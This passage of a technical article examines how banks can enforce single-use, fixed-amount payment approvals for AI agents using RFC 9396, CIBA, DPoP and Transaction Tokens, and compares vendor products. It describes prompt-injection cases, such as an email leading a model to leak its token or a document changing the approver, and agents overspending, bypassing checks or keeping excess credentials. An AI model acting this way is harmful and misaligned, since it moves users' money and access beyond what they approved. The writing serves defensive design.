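The omission is reasonable in a general standard. `authorization_details` also covers permissions meant for repeated use, such as reading an account balance, and the RFC leaves the meaning of each type to its designer. The definition of a single-payment type should therefore state that "initiate" works once. The payment API has to enforce that limit because the authorization server doesn't see the payment orders.

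### Two orders at the same moment

The obvious way to enforce single use is to look up whether the approval is unused, pay, and then mark it as used. This fails if two copies of the order arrive together:

| Time | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Looks up the approval: unused | |
| 1 ms | | Looks up the approval: unused |
| 5 ms | Pays EUR 123.50 | |
| 6 ms | | Pays EUR 123.50 |
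| 9 ms | Marks the approval as used | |
| 10 ms | | Marks the approval as used |

The user has paid EUR 247. An attacker could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by accident if an agent runs two parallel workers or a client resends an order after a short timeout.

The lookup and the update have to be atomic, meaning that no other order can get in between them. A database can do this with a table that accepts only one row for each approval and action:

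```sql
CREATE TABLE used_approvals (
  approval_id  TEXT NOT NULL,
  action       TEXT NOT NULL,
  payment_id   TEXT NOT NULL,
  PRIMARY KEY (approval_id, action)
);
```

The `execute_once` function then works like this:

1. It starts a database transaction and inserts a row with the `approval_id`, the action "initiate" and a new payment number.
2. If the table already has a row for that approval and action, the function pays nothing and returns the result of the existing payment.
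3. Otherwise, it creates the payment in the same transaction and commits both.

If two orders arrive together, the database accepts one row and rejects the other, so the bank pays EUR 123.50 only once. All the bank's payment servers must use the same table, because two data centres with separate copies could each accept an order, and the bank would pay twice.

Returning the existing result is better than returning an error. If the bank's first response got lost, the agent learns from its second attempt that the payment went through and has no reason to ask the user to approve it again.

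An idempotency key, a label that a client repeats when it resends a request, doesn't replace this table. The client chooses the key, so an agent could request a second payment under a new key, but it can't choose a new `approval_id`.

The payment network is usually a separate system outside the database transaction, so the bank should commit the row before contacting it. If the bank's server crashes between the two steps, the payment may not happen. In the opposite order, a crash could make it happen twice. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) treats a timeout at this point as an unknown state, in which the bank must find out from the network what happened before it submits anything again.

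### Using up the payment, not the token

Revoking the access token after the first payment stops a second payment, but it also blocks the "status" requests that the token for Merchant A permits. Suppose the bank pays and revokes the token, but its response gets lost. The agent asks for the payment's status, gets an invalid token error, and can't tell whether Merchant A has the money. It may then ask the user for a new approval. She has no reason to think the first payment worked, so she approves, and the bank pays twice under two valid approvals.

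The bank should therefore keep a separate record for each action:

| Action | How often it works | Which payment it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| initiate | Once per approval | The approved payment |
| status | Any number of times until the token expires | Only the payment number stored for this approval |
| cancel, if the type includes it | Once | Only the payment number stored for this approval |

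A successful cancellation must not make "initiate" available again. If it did, an agent could pay, cancel and pay again weeks later, when the user believes the matter is closed.

### How open banking marks a consent as used

UK banks already keep a record of this kind, though for an API that doesn't use RFC 9396. According to Open Banking UK's *Domestic Payments Consents*, the client first registers the payment with the bank, which stores it as a consent and assigns it an identifier. The consent then has one of four status codes:

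| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AWAU | The consent is waiting for the user |
| RJCT | The user or the bank has rejected it |
| AUTH | The user has authorised it |
| COND | The client has successfully created a payment with it |

Santander calls the last state "Consumed" in the description of its version 4.0 API, meaning that the bank has accepted the payment order. The money may not have arrived yet, so a client still has to check the status of the payment itself.

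The bank accepts requests to check the account for sufficient funds only while the code is AUTH, and must answer them with an error after the payment. It must also reject a second payment order, so it has to change the code atomically. If the code changes only after the payment, the bank can read AUTH for two simultaneous orders.

Brazil's open-finance system treats failure differently. According to Celcoin, a payment provider there, a consent becomes CONSUMED if the payment succeeds or if the bank returns HTTP code 422, meaning it could not process the payment. After any other code, the consent stays AUTHORISED for up to 60 minutes from its start.

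For agents, the Brazilian rule that a failed payment uses up the approval seems safer. If the approval stays open, an agent can keep trying until the user's salary arrives, and then pay when she no longer expects it. If the approval is used up, she only has to answer one more prompt. But when an order doesn't match the approval, the bank hasn't attempted a payment, so the approval should stay available. Otherwise, a single wrong digit from the agent would waste it.

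The rule on other codes is riskier. If the bank pays but an intermediate server returns a timeout error, the rule, read literally, leaves the consent AUTHORISED even though the money has gone. A bank should use its own payment records, not the code the client received, to decide whether an approval is still usable.

### Refresh tokens and short lifetimes

Lodderstedt and colleagues expect server software to add the approved details to refreshed access tokens by default, so each new token again permits a payment of EUR 123.50 to Merchant A.

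Refreshing a token can defeat the record of used approvals. Many JWTs have their own identifier, and if a developer uses it as the table's key, the refreshed token will have a new identifier with no row in the table, and the bank will pay again. The `approval_id` prevents this if the authorization server creates it when the user approves and copies it into every token from that grant. The transaction identifier `txn` in RFC 9396's sample token may not work as the key, because the RFC describes it as a way to trace a transaction and doesn't require it to stay the same after a refresh.

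Refresh token rotation, which replaces the token at each use, wouldn't help either, because each new token grants the same access as the old one. Fett and colleagues forbid rotation except in extraordinary circumstances. They see no security benefit in it when clients authenticate and tokens are sender-constrained, and a client that fails to store the new token would lose its access.

For a single payment, the simplest choice is to issue no refresh token. If the payment takes days to settle, though, the agent may need one to check the status later. RFC 9396 lets the authorization server decide what a refreshed token permits if the client doesn't specify it, so the server can grant "initiate" and "status" in the first token and only "status" in later ones. It should also refuse a client that asks for "initiate" again when refreshing. The server has to enforce this limit because, under the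 RFC, a client's request for a status-only token leaves the user's original authorization unchanged.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage from a missing record but don't replace the record. An agent that sends one order a second could still move EUR 14,820 before a two-minute token expires. In Brazil, according to Celcoin, access tokens last 15 minutes and the client can refresh them three times, for a total of 60 minutes. A short lifetime is more useful for stopping an agent from making the payment hours after the user approved it, when her balance or wishes may have changed.

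### What sender-constrained tokens prevent

DPoP and mutual TLS (RFC 8705) both provide sender-constrained tokens. DPoP uses a signed proof for each call. With mutual TLS, the client proves its identity with a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the token works only with that certificate.

| Situation | Does a sender-constrained token prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger finds the token in a log and uses it | Yes |
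| A stranger finds the token and a fresh DPoP proof | Only if the API rejects proofs it has already seen |
| The agent repeats the approved order | No |
| The agent changes the amount or the payee | No |
| The agent forwards another program's order as its own | No |
| Malicious code runs inside the client | No |

The IETF's *RFC 9449*, which defines DPoP, suggests that servers store each proof's identifier and decline a second call with the same one. This limits each proof to one call, but it doesn't stop the agent from repeating an action. The agent's client holds the key, so it can sign ten proofs and send ten valid orders.

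The proof doesn't cover the body of the call, so Fett and colleagues warn that someone who captures a proof might reuse it with a different amount or destination account. They suggest remedies including signed orders, mutual TLS and short-lived nonces, values that the server issues and the client must include in its proofs. A payment API that compares each order with the approval already rejects a changed amount. If the attacker resends the original order, the API finds the row in its table and doesn't pay again.

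Keeping the key in secure hardware, so that nobody can copy it, has limits too. According to the IETF, an attacker who can run code inside the client can still have the hardware sign new proofs while the client is online. The attacker could also create proofs with future dates and use them elsewhere. The RFC's example is a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and later uses them on another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls. An agent that can call the signing function could do the same. Requiring unpredictable values from the server prevents proofs from being prepared in advance, because the client can't sign a value before receiving it.

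### Keeping the token away from the model

The agent's developer has to decide which part of the agent holds the token. In a careless design, the token appears in the model's input, and the model writes the call to the bank itself. An attacker could then use hidden instructions in an email to get the model to paste the token into a reply. The token also ends up in the conversation log, which support staff or another company may be able to read.

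In the safer design, ordinary code holds the token and the key. The model can call one function, `submit_approved_payment`, whose only argument is the invoice number. The code looks up the token, builds the payment order from the details the authorization server returned, and sends it. A manipulated model therefore can't change the amount or the account.

This protects the token only if the model can't access the code in some other way. Many agents can run shell commands, which may let them read the token from a file or the program's memory. The code should therefore run under a separate account or on another machine. The bank can't check any of this, so it still needs its own comparison.

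*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested Open Agent Passport, software that intercepts each of a model's tool calls and checks it against written rules before the call runs. No language model takes part in the decision. In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers persuaded the model to misbehave 74.6% of the time under permissive rules, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under restrictive rules. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds.

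The result supports enforcing limits outside the model, but Uchibeke's company develops the software, and the figures mostly compare loose rules with strict ones. The check also differs from the bank's check in two ways.

The check runs in the agent's own framework, and Uchibeke assumes that the framework is trustworthy and always calls it. An agent that bypasses the framework also bypasses the check. A payment API doesn't have this weakness, because the money can't move without going through the API.

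The rules are also general limits. The sample rules allow up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day, so an agent could repeat a $123.50 payment up to 202 times in a day. Besides "allow" and "deny", the design includes a third answer that refers the action to a person, but the published software doesn't implement it yet.

### A credential for one transaction

Blackburn and colleagues, executives of the identity company ChainIT, propose making the credential single-use. Their system first computes a digest of the payment by canonical hashing, which means writing the fields in a fixed order and format before hashing them. The digest covers the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, fees, payment network, purpose or invoice hash, validity period and one-time value.

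When a person has to approve the payment, the approval applies to that digest. The system then checks that all conditions still hold and issues a credential that lasts seconds or minutes. A gateway in front of the payment network recomputes the digest from the actual payment instruction. It pays only if the digests match and nobody has used the credential, and it uses up the credential in the process.

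If someone changes the supplier's account after the first of two required approvals, the digest changes and the approval no longer counts. A field-by-field comparison would also catch this, but only if the developer remembered to include every field. With the digest, a change to any field causes a refusal unless the designer left that field out of the hash. However, a harmless difference such as "123.5" instead of "123.50" also changes the digest if the format rules don't cover it, and a mismatch doesn't show which field differs.

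The proposal also avoids using one token for both paying and checking the status. The agent has a longer-lived session credential for its other work, and the gateway must reject that credential for payments. The bank can let the single-use credential expire without cutting off the agent's access to other functions.

The paper's system also reserves money before it issues the credential. In the paper's example, an agent has $5,000 of its monthly limit left and submits two payments of $4,000 at the same time. The system reserves the money for one and refuses the other. The table of used approvals would not prevent the overspending, because the two payments are different and each is valid on its own. Banks need something similar if a user gives an agent an overall budget as well as individual approvals.

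For a single payment, a bank can get most of this protection from RFC 9396 with an `approval_id`, a strict comparison and an atomic record. Blackburn and colleagues contrast their design with Rich Authorization Requests, which they say express what a client may request. Their description of the standard is fair, but it leaves out what a payment API can do with the details it receives.

The paper describes an architecture and reports no measurements. Existing payment networks don't generally accept the credential, so the protection depends on the gateway. An agent with another way into the account could bypass the gateway. The remaining risks the paper lists include an attacker who takes over a legitimate agent while it can still use its key, and an authorized person who believes a false invoice.

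The credential also doesn't always reflect a person's decision. In the paper's example, the agent may pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 without a person's approval. If one of those suppliers sends a false invoice for $3,800 and the agent treats it as genuine, the system can issue a valid credential for exactly that payment, and the gateway will accept it once.

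## Handling changed details, several steps and sub-agents

The bank's check works because the user approved one fixed payment, but the details can change before the agent acts. Suppose she approves EUR 123.50 for Merchant A, and the merchant then adds EUR 2.50 for delivery. The payment API refuses the agent's order for EUR 126.00 because it doesn't match the amount she approved.

### A price that rises to EUR 126.00

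The strictest design is to refuse the order and ask the user again. Without a new approval, the agent can spend at most EUR 123.50. But once she approves the new price, the agent may hold two valid approvals, worth EUR 249.50 together. The second has its own `approval_id`, so the table of used approvals doesn't connect it with the first. The new request should identify the approval it replaces, and the bank should cancel the old one in the same step that activates the new one. If the agent has already paid the EUR 123.50, the bank should refuse the replacement, and the client can ask for the missing EUR 2.50.

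Another design is to let the user approve a maximum of EUR 130.00 in advance. The agent can spend only EUR 130.00 if the maximum applies to the total, but it can spend EUR 1,300.00 in ten payments if the maximum applies to each payment and nothing limits their number. If the authorization details type doesn't fix the payee, the agent can pay anyone.

The bank could also offer a range with a fixed payee and an expiry time:

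```json
{
  "type": "https://bank.example/types/bounded-payment-v1",
  "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
  "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
  "amountRange": { "minimum": "120.00", "maximum": "130.00", "currency": "EUR" },
  "expires": "2026-10-08T18:00:00Z",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "reference": "Invoice 2041"
}
```

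If "initiate" can be used only once, as in the single-payment type, the agent can make one payment of up to EUR 130.00 to Merchant A before 18:00 UTC.

| What the user approves | Possible payees | Most the agent can spend without asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly EUR 123.50, once | Merchant A | EUR 123.50 |
| At most EUR 130.00 in total | Anyone, unless the type fixes the payee | EUR 130.00 |
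| At most EUR 130.00 per payment | Anyone, unless the type fixes the payee | EUR 130.00 times the number of payments |
| EUR 120.00 to EUR 130.00, once, before 18:00 | Merchant A | EUR 130.00 |

A total that covers several payments needs a running sum, and the bank has to check and update it atomically:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET spent = spent + :amount
WHERE approval_id = :approval_id
  AND spent + :amount <= maximum;
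```

If the statement changes no row, the bank refuses the payment. A budget also makes retries harder to recognise, because two orders for EUR 60.00 could be two purchases or one purchase sent twice, and the `approval_id` is the same in both cases. Here the bank does need an idempotency key from the client. If the client gets the key wrong, the budget's total still limits the loss.

The amounts in the JSON are strings, so a developer might compare them as text. In alphabetical order, "1260.00" comes after "120.00" and before "130.00", so the API would accept an order for EUR 1,260.00. The API must convert the amounts to decimal numbers before comparing them.

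The range suits a price likely to change while the user is asleep. For an invoice with a fixed sum, the range doesn't benefit her, and a manipulated agent could pay EUR 130.00 when the merchant asked for EUR 126.00. The approval screen should therefore show "Pay up to EUR 130.00" as the main amount, because she could lose that much.

### Deciding whether a request asks for more

A client can also request an access token with only part of what the user approved, and the authorization server must then check whether the request stays within the approval. Section 6.1 of RFC 9396 leaves the rule for this check to each authorization details type.

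Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an easy case. A user has allowed a client to list her accounts and read their balances and transactions, and the client now asks for a token that only permits listing accounts. The server checks that the approval contains an object of the same type, that its actions include `list_accounts`, and that the request names no new location. These checks are enough because each value in the lists adds a separate right, so a shorter list means less access.

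Payments don't work that way, since removing the payee from a payment gives the agent more freedom. A developer might nevertheless write this rule:

```python
# Faulty
def within(new, old):
    return all(old.get(field) == value for field, value in new.items())
```

The rule accepts a request if every field in it matches the approval, so a request containing only the type and location passes. If the server copies that request into the token, the token has no amount or payee. The rule is also too strict in other cases, refusing a client that requests only `"status"` because `["status"]` doesn't equal `["initiate", "status"]`.

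The RFC has an example of such a short request. The client sends the type `payment_initiation` and one location to request all the payment rights already approved for that location. To handle this safely, the authorization server has to use the request to select the approved object and then copy the amount and payee from the approval. The example is also hard to reconcile with the rule that the authorization server must reject objects with missing required fields, which applies to token requests too. The designer of a payment type can avoid the problem by requiring complete objects everywhere.

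For the bounded payment, a correct rule is:

```python
from decimal import Decimal

SAME = ["type", "locations", "creditorAccount",
        "creditorName", "reference"]

def within(new, old):
    if set(new) != set(old):
        return False
    if any(new[field] != old[field] for field in SAME):
        return False
    n, o = new["amountRange"], old["amountRange"]
    return (set(new["actions"]) <= set(old["actions"])
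            and n["currency"] == o["currency"]
            and Decimal(n["minimum"]) >= Decimal(o["minimum"])
            and Decimal(n["maximum"]) <= Decimal(o["maximum"])
            and parse_time(new["expires"]) <= parse_time(old["expires"]))
```

The function assumes the server has already validated both objects against the schema. Like a refreshed token, the new token must keep the old `approval_id`, so that the client can't make a separate payment with each token.

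The rule for the single-payment type is even simpler. The amount must equal the one the user approved. Paying EUR 100.00 towards Invoice 2041 would be a part payment, which the user didn't approve and which would leave the invoice open.

### Merging new details into an old grant

Lodderstedt and colleagues say that server software should let a deployment merge newly requested details with those the user approved earlier, but they don't define how. Suppose the user approves one bounded payment on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the server keeps the more generous value of each field:

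| | Monday's approval | Tuesday's approval | Merged object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Merchant A | Merchant B | Merchant A or B |
| Maximum | EUR 130.00 | EUR 20.00 | EUR 130.00 |
| Expires | Thursday | 31 December | 31 December |

The agent can now pay Merchant B EUR 130.00 in December. The user never approved that payment, and accurate approval screens on both days wouldn't have warned her about it.

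The server should keep the two approvals as separate objects with separate identifiers, and preferably issue a separate token for each. Even then, the grant can grow without her noticing. If Tuesday's screen shows only Merchant B, she may not remember that Monday's payment is still open. The screen could also list unused approvals for the same client and let her cancel them.

### When the payment API states what is missing

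After a refusal, the client has to find out which approval it lacks. The proposal for publishing type schemas also addresses this, but it has changed since June 2026. In Zehavi's June version, the API returned HTTP status 403 with the error `insufficient_authorization_details` and could include the missing details in the response body. That individual draft ended at version 06 in August, and a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group replaced it.

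Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, now calls the error `insufficient_authorization` and uses status 401. This is version 00 of the working-group draft, dated 23 August 2026. It is still work in progress, so the names could change again. For the order of EUR 126.00, the API's response would look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_authorization",
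  error_description="The approval covers EUR 123.50, not EUR 126.00",
  authorization_remediation=eyJhdXRob3JpemF0aW9uX2RldGFpbHMi...
```

The last value is encoded JSON with a complete `authorization_details` object for EUR 126.00. The client can put this object into a new CIBA request, since the draft allows any flow that supports RFC 9396. A client written for the June version wouldn't recognise the response. It might treat the 401 as an expired token, refresh the token, and receive another one for EUR 123.50.

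The object repeats the agent's order, including any mistakes, so a client that forwards it automatically can send a prompt to the user's phone for a mistaken order of EUR 1,235.00. The client should forward the object only if the payee is unchanged and the increase in the amount is small. The approval screen should show the change, for example "EUR 126.00, previously EUR 123.50".

Zehavi's draft also tries to prevent endless requests. The API can include an `authorization_reference`, a short label for the required details. If a client gets a new token and the API refuses it with the same label, the client must stop. But the API may not send this label for single-use tokens, so for a payment to Merchant A, the client has to rely on the draft's general retry limit. The draft recommends one retry with a stored token, one new authorization and then failure. Without this limit, a price that changes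 every few minutes could produce a new prompt each time.

The label also helps a client find a reusable token it already has, and the client may try other reusable tokens for the same server. In the draft's example, a token for recurring direct debits of up to $100 can authorize a debit of $80. The draft doesn't specify whether the $100 limit applies to each debit or to all of them combined, and its sample direct-debit object contains no amount. If the limit applies to each debit, five debits of $80 would be allowed and would total $400.

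An agent can also bypass the user by trying other tokens. If it has an old approval for up to EUR 200.00 to Merchant A, it could use that approval for the EUR 126.00 order without asking her. The bank can prevent this by requiring every approval to name an invoice.

### A flight, a hotel and a refund

Now suppose the user asks her agent to book a trip. The flight costs EUR 240.00 and the hotel about EUR 300.00. If the hotel booking fails, the agent should cancel the flight and get the money back. She could approve three limited actions:

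| Step | Who carries it out | What the approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the flight | Her bank | Exactly EUR 240.00 to the airline, once |
| Pay for the hotel | Her bank | EUR 280.00 to EUR 320.00 to the hotel, once |
| Cancel the flight | The airline | Only this booking, within 24 hours, with the refund going to the account that paid |

The agent can spend at most EUR 560.00. A single budget of EUR 560.00 for both companies would have the same total, but the agent could spend all of it at the hotel.

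If the user approves both payments in one prompt, each object in the approval needs its own identifier, which the bank adds to the key of the table of used approvals. If the key contained only the `approval_id` and the action, the bank would find the flight payment's "initiate" row when the agent tried to pay for the hotel. It would treat the hotel order as a repeat and return the result of the flight payment, and an agent that checked only for success would report that the hotel was paid. The bank also has to define a request type that may contain two payments, because the single-payment rule allows only one.

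The airline and the bank should each receive only the details that concern them. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend filtering the details in a signed token to suit its intended recipient, so the client would get one token for the bank and another for the airline.

No approval can guarantee that both bookings succeed. The agent can reduce the risk by placing temporary holds on the flight and the hotel before asking the user to approve the bookings at the held prices. If the hotel hold expires after the agent has paid for the flight, the user may be left with a flight they don't want.

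The cancellation needs as much care as the payments. An agent that can cancel at any time could do so the night before departure, after reading a malicious email. The 24-hour limit prevents that, but the airline can't easily check whether the hotel booking failed. If the user is likely to be awake, it is safer to ask her to approve the cancellation when it is needed.

A refund, like a cancelled payment, should not make the flight approval usable again. With an overall budget, the bank could add refunded money back once the money arrives, but not when the airline promises it. If the airline kept a EUR 40.00 cancellation fee and the bank restored the full EUR 240.00 each time, ten bookings and cancellations would cost EUR 400.00 in fees without using up any of the budget.

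### Handing the hotel to a sub-agent

The agent may pass the hotel booking to a specialised sub-agent at another company, but it should not pass on the original access token. If the token is sender-constrained, the sub-agent can't use it without the main agent's key. Otherwise, the sub-agent can use every right in the token, including the flight payment.

Token exchange, which the IETF defined in RFC 8693, offers a better way. The client sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a different one, for example for another recipient or with a narrower scope. RFC 8693 is older than RFC 9396 and doesn't mention `authorization_details`. Lodderstedt and colleagues expect server software to add approved details to access tokens under any grant type, but the result depends on the implementation:

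| Information | What can happen in the exchange |
|---|---|
| The user's identity | The new token normally keeps it |
| The sub-agent's identity | The server can add it in the `act` claim, which names the party acting for the user |
| The amount and payee | They disappear if the server copies only the scope |
| The `approval_id` | It disappears if the server creates a new one or leaves it out |
| The client's key | The server should replace it with the sub-agent's key |

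Losing the amount and payee is harmless if the payment API rejects tokens without those details, but if the API falls back on a "payments" scope, the sub-agent can pay anyone. Losing the `approval_id` lets the main agent and the sub-agent each pay the hotel once, so together they can spend EUR 640.00 against a EUR 320.00 limit.

For this booking, the authorization server should issue a token that contains only the hotel payment, works only with the sub-agent's key and keeps the original identifiers. The sub-agent could still pay EUR 320.00 when the hotel asked for EUR 290.00, but it couldn't use the token for the flight. A type definition can also forbid token exchange, which is a sensible default for single payments because the user approved a request from one named client.

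### Transaction Tokens behind the payment API

The details can also get lost inside the bank. The payment API may pass an order to separate services for fraud checks, accounting and the payment network, and each needs the details the user approved. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a short-lived signed token to carry them.

The API exchanges the client's access token for a Transaction Token at a central token service, then sends the new token with its internal calls. Every service passes it on unchanged. The `tctx` field contains the facts that must stay the same, such as the amount. The Transaction Token draft is at version 11, from July 2026. The working group has reached consensus on it and plans to submit it for the IETF's final review by December.

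The signature protects whatever the token service puts into `tctx`, which may not be what the user approved. The draft's example is a request to buy 100 Microsoft shares, where the action, the share and the quantity all come from the client's call. If a bank copied this pattern without first comparing the order with the approval, an agent's order for EUR 1,235.00 would reach every internal service with a valid signature even though the user had approved a different amount.

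Tulshibagwale and colleagues require the token service to check that the new token's scope is no wider than the original's. They have no such rule for the amount or payee, and their draft doesn't refer to RFC 9396. If the service can't determine the original token's scope, it must refuse the request. This is a problem for a payment token that deliberately has no "payments" scope. A developer could avoid the refusal by adding that scope, but that would restore the general permission that the structured details were meant to replace. The bank should instead tell the token service which narrow internal scope corresponds to each authorization details type.

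A safe Transaction Token for Merchant A could contain:

```json
{
  "aud": "bank-internal.example",
  "txn": "b5d0c0e4-6b7f-4f0e-9a53-1f7a2c9e8d10",
  "sub": "24400320",
  "req_wl": "payments-api.bank-internal.example",
  "scope": "payment.execute-approved",
  "iat": 1791342900,
  "exp": 1791342930,
  "tctx": {
    "approval_id": "7c1f9e52-3b0a-4d86-9a57-e2c4180bd6f3",
    "instructedAmount": { "amount": "123.50", "currency": "EUR" },
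    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
    "reference": "Invoice 2041"
  }
}
```

The `txn` identifier can't replace the `approval_id` because if an agent sends the same order twice, the token service creates two Transaction Tokens with different `txn` values. A service can use `txn` to refuse a token it has already received, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues concede that this may not work when several instances of the service don't share records.

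Internal services must also ignore any claims they don't recognize, so an old accounting service might check the scope, ignore the amount in `tctx`, and book whatever amount the call contains. The bank therefore has to test each service that can change the payment.

When a service asks for a replacement token, the draft allows it to narrow the permitted actions but not to expand them. Deciding whether a change expands them requires a rule for each type, as with RFC 9396. For example, lowering the maximum narrows a bounded payment, but changing the payee doesn't.

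Transaction Tokens are valid only within one organisation's trust domain, so the sub-agent at another company can't use the bank's. *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) proposes a way to carry a transaction's context to a partner without exposing internal tokens. A separate IETF draft extends Transaction Tokens to chains of agents, replacing the token at each handover but preserving the identities of the user and the original actor. Those identities help trace a payment, but the services still need the amount and payee to check it.

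### Access that the agent gains after the approval

An approved purchase can give an agent new powers. If the agent rents a server, the provider may return a login for it, and that login may give the agent much more access than the user expected. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, call this the post-fulfillment activation gap.

In one example, a user allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The payment is correct and the provider delivers the computer, but the agent also receives an administrator credential with access to outside networks. A bank that compared the payment with an RFC 9396 approval would find nothing wrong, because the amount and payee match.

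Two other examples show why limiting spending isn't enough. An agent could use four account names to sign up for four free workers when its user allowed only one. No payment takes place, so the bank never sees a request. Or an agent could get a refund for a purchase but keep the credential that came with it, so it still has access after the user gets her money back.

Zhu and Wang put a broker between the provider and the agent. The process has six steps:

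1. The agent proposes a purchase.
2. The system reserves the money or other resource it needs.
3. The broker sends the request to the provider.
4. The broker puts whatever comes back in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. A separate component reads the provider's records to find out what the new resource can actually do.
6. The system activates the resource only if those powers fit the user's limits.

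The agent receives a reference to the credential, never the credential itself. The reference works only through the broker, which checks each protected action again. The administrator credential would stay in quarantine at step 6.

The system also evaluates limits across approvals. If the user allows one active sub-agent, a second approval from the same issuer under the same policy doesn't permit another. Some rules cover combinations of permissions, which separate lists of allowed permissions can't express. For example, an agent may have access to private data or permission to publish, but not both.

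The researchers tested their design on 60 prepared sequences of events. It accepted all 20 harmless ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test with Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, none of 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start request. The researchers chose these cases in advance, so the results show that the software follows its rules but don't show how well it would withstand an attacker looking for a gap. Both researchers work at Accentrust, the company named in the paper.

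The protection also depends on the broker handling every purchase and every protected action. An agent that can sign up for a service through an ordinary browser could bypass the broker. The broker must also get reliable information from providers, which may be hard. The researchers examined 32 units of documentation from five sources, and none alone supplied everything the activation decision requires.

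An authorization details type for renting a server can contain some of the same limits. It could fix the role, network access and deletion date as well as the price, and the user would see them on her phone. The cloud provider, as the resource server, would then have to refuse to create a server with a wider role. Amazon's cloud already separates permission to start a server from permission to give it a particular role. If the provider doesn't enforce the approved role, the broker has to compare it with the role on the delivered server before the agent can log in.

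## Choosing and testing an implementation

A bank with a payment API often buys its authorization server, so it has to check whether a product accepts `authorization_details` in a CIBA request. RFC 9396 and CIBA are separate standards, and a supplier can support one without the other. A supplier's documentation is good evidence of what its product accepts, but not of how secure the product is.

### What the products accept

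Auth0's product comes closest to what the payment to Merchant A needs. It accepts `authorization_details` at its CIBA endpoint, passes them to the user's phone and returns them to the client with the access token. The bank should check that the payment API receives them too.

The developer must register each type for the API before a client can request it, but Auth0 checks only that an object's type is registered. A payment with no IBAN or with an unknown "priority" field would therefore reach the user. According to Auth0's *Configure Rich Authorization Requests*, one array may contain several objects of the same type, so a request for two payments also passes this check.

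A bank can fix this with a gateway that checks each request against the schema before forwarding it to Auth0. The payment API should check the approved object against the same schema, because comparing the order with the approval doesn't reveal extra fields in the approval.

The bank can use Auth0's Guardian app for the approval screen or build its own app with the Guardian software kit. The kit has a function that returns all objects of one type from the `authorization_details` array. If the bank's app displayed only the payments from this function, the user wouldn't see a request for the account history in the same array. Auth0 tells developers to show every relevant type. Developers also can't use Actions, Auth0's customisation scripts, to change the details during a CIBA flow, so the bank would need another way to add the account that the user chooses to pay from.

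Ping Identity lists the request parameters for its cloud service in */oauth2/bc-authorize* and those for PingFederate 11.3 in *Client-initiated backchannel authentication endpoint*. Neither list includes `authorization_details`. The servers may still support it, and newer PingFederate versions may differ, but a successful reply wouldn't prove support because a CIBA server ignores parameters it doesn't recognise. The cloud service's sample binding message asks the user to allow a GBP 50 transfer between two accounts. If only a scope carried that permission, the payment API would have no approved amount to check the transfer against.

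Descope's *CIBA for AI Agents With Claude Code Hooks* is a tutorial with complete code. A coding agent tries to read a file, and a hook (a script that runs after the agent's tool call) asks the user for approval by email. The message reads "Claude agent is requesting access: files.read" but doesn't include the file's name. After approval, the hook repeats the original call with the token, which the model never sees.

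The sample server, however, checks only that the token is valid and has the scope `files.read`. It then opens whatever path the call contains, so a token that the user approved for one file would open any other file the server can read. The model also fills in the approver's email address, and the server never checks that the approver owns the file. If a malicious document caused the model to enter another account holder's address, that person could approve the request.

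Truora's *Approval requests (Consent Gate)* describes almost the opposite design. It requires `authorization_details` and builds the whole approval screen from them, but the only type it supports holds a title, formatted text, images, attachments and an optional form, with no fields for an amount or a payee. The token contains only scopes. The client fetches the decision from a separate address, together with a checksum of the exact prompt the user saw.

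The checksum can help settle a dispute over what she approved. It can't replace the payment check, because a payment API would need the checksum's exact format to recompute it, and Truora lists only what it covers. The client also writes the prompt, so a manipulated agent could describe a payment in up to 64 KB of misleading text. Making the payment API Truora's client would be safer. The API would build the prompt from the agent's order, wait for the decision and then pay from its own stored copy of the order, so the agent would never hold the approval.

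Truora delivers the result by push. Unlike a standard push client, a Truora client that misses the call can read the decision later, using any of its tokens with the `approval:read` scope.

ConnectID is a scheme with its own profile, not a product. In that profile, Postnikov makes `authorization_details` mandatory for a one-off card payment, but the section on accessing protected resources reads only "Not required". The profile therefore has no rule for comparing the payment with the approval or for refusing a second payment. Its example also gives the amount as a JSON number, 222.22, which would be invalid under a type that requires strings.

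The sample requests in the draft are also inconsistent. The decoded version has only the scope "openid", but the encoded version above it still has "openid payments", as in the FAPI-CIBA sample. A developer who copies the encoded text into a test will request the broad scope.

| | `authorization_details` in CIBA | What the phone shows | What the client gets | Left to the resource server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
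| Auth0 | Yes, optional | The details, the message and any scopes | A token and the details | Every check except the type |
| Ping Identity (both servers) | Not listed | The message | A token for the scopes | Everything about the individual payment |
| Descope | Not used in the tutorial | The message | A token for the scope | Which file, and whose |
| Truora | Yes, but only display text | The client's prompt and any scopes | A token for the scopes, and a checksum on request | Linking the decision to an action |
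| Postnikov (ConnectID) | Yes, mandatory for card payments | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

For a payment, a bank could build on Auth0 if it adds the gateway and its own payment check. With the other products, it would have to store the approved details itself.

### How long a binding message can be

Length limits are another reason to keep payment details out of the binding message. Merchant A's IBAN has 22 characters, and the message "Pay Merchant A 123.50" has 21.

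| Product | Stated limit | Does the IBAN fit? | Does K7QF fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmit Security | 20 characters, no spaces | No | Yes |
| PingFederate 11.3 | 20 alphanumeric characters | No | Yes |
| Ping's cloud service | 100 characters | Yes | Yes |
| Auth0 | None in its parameter list | Test it | Yes |
| Truora | Ignores the message | Not applicable | Not applicable |

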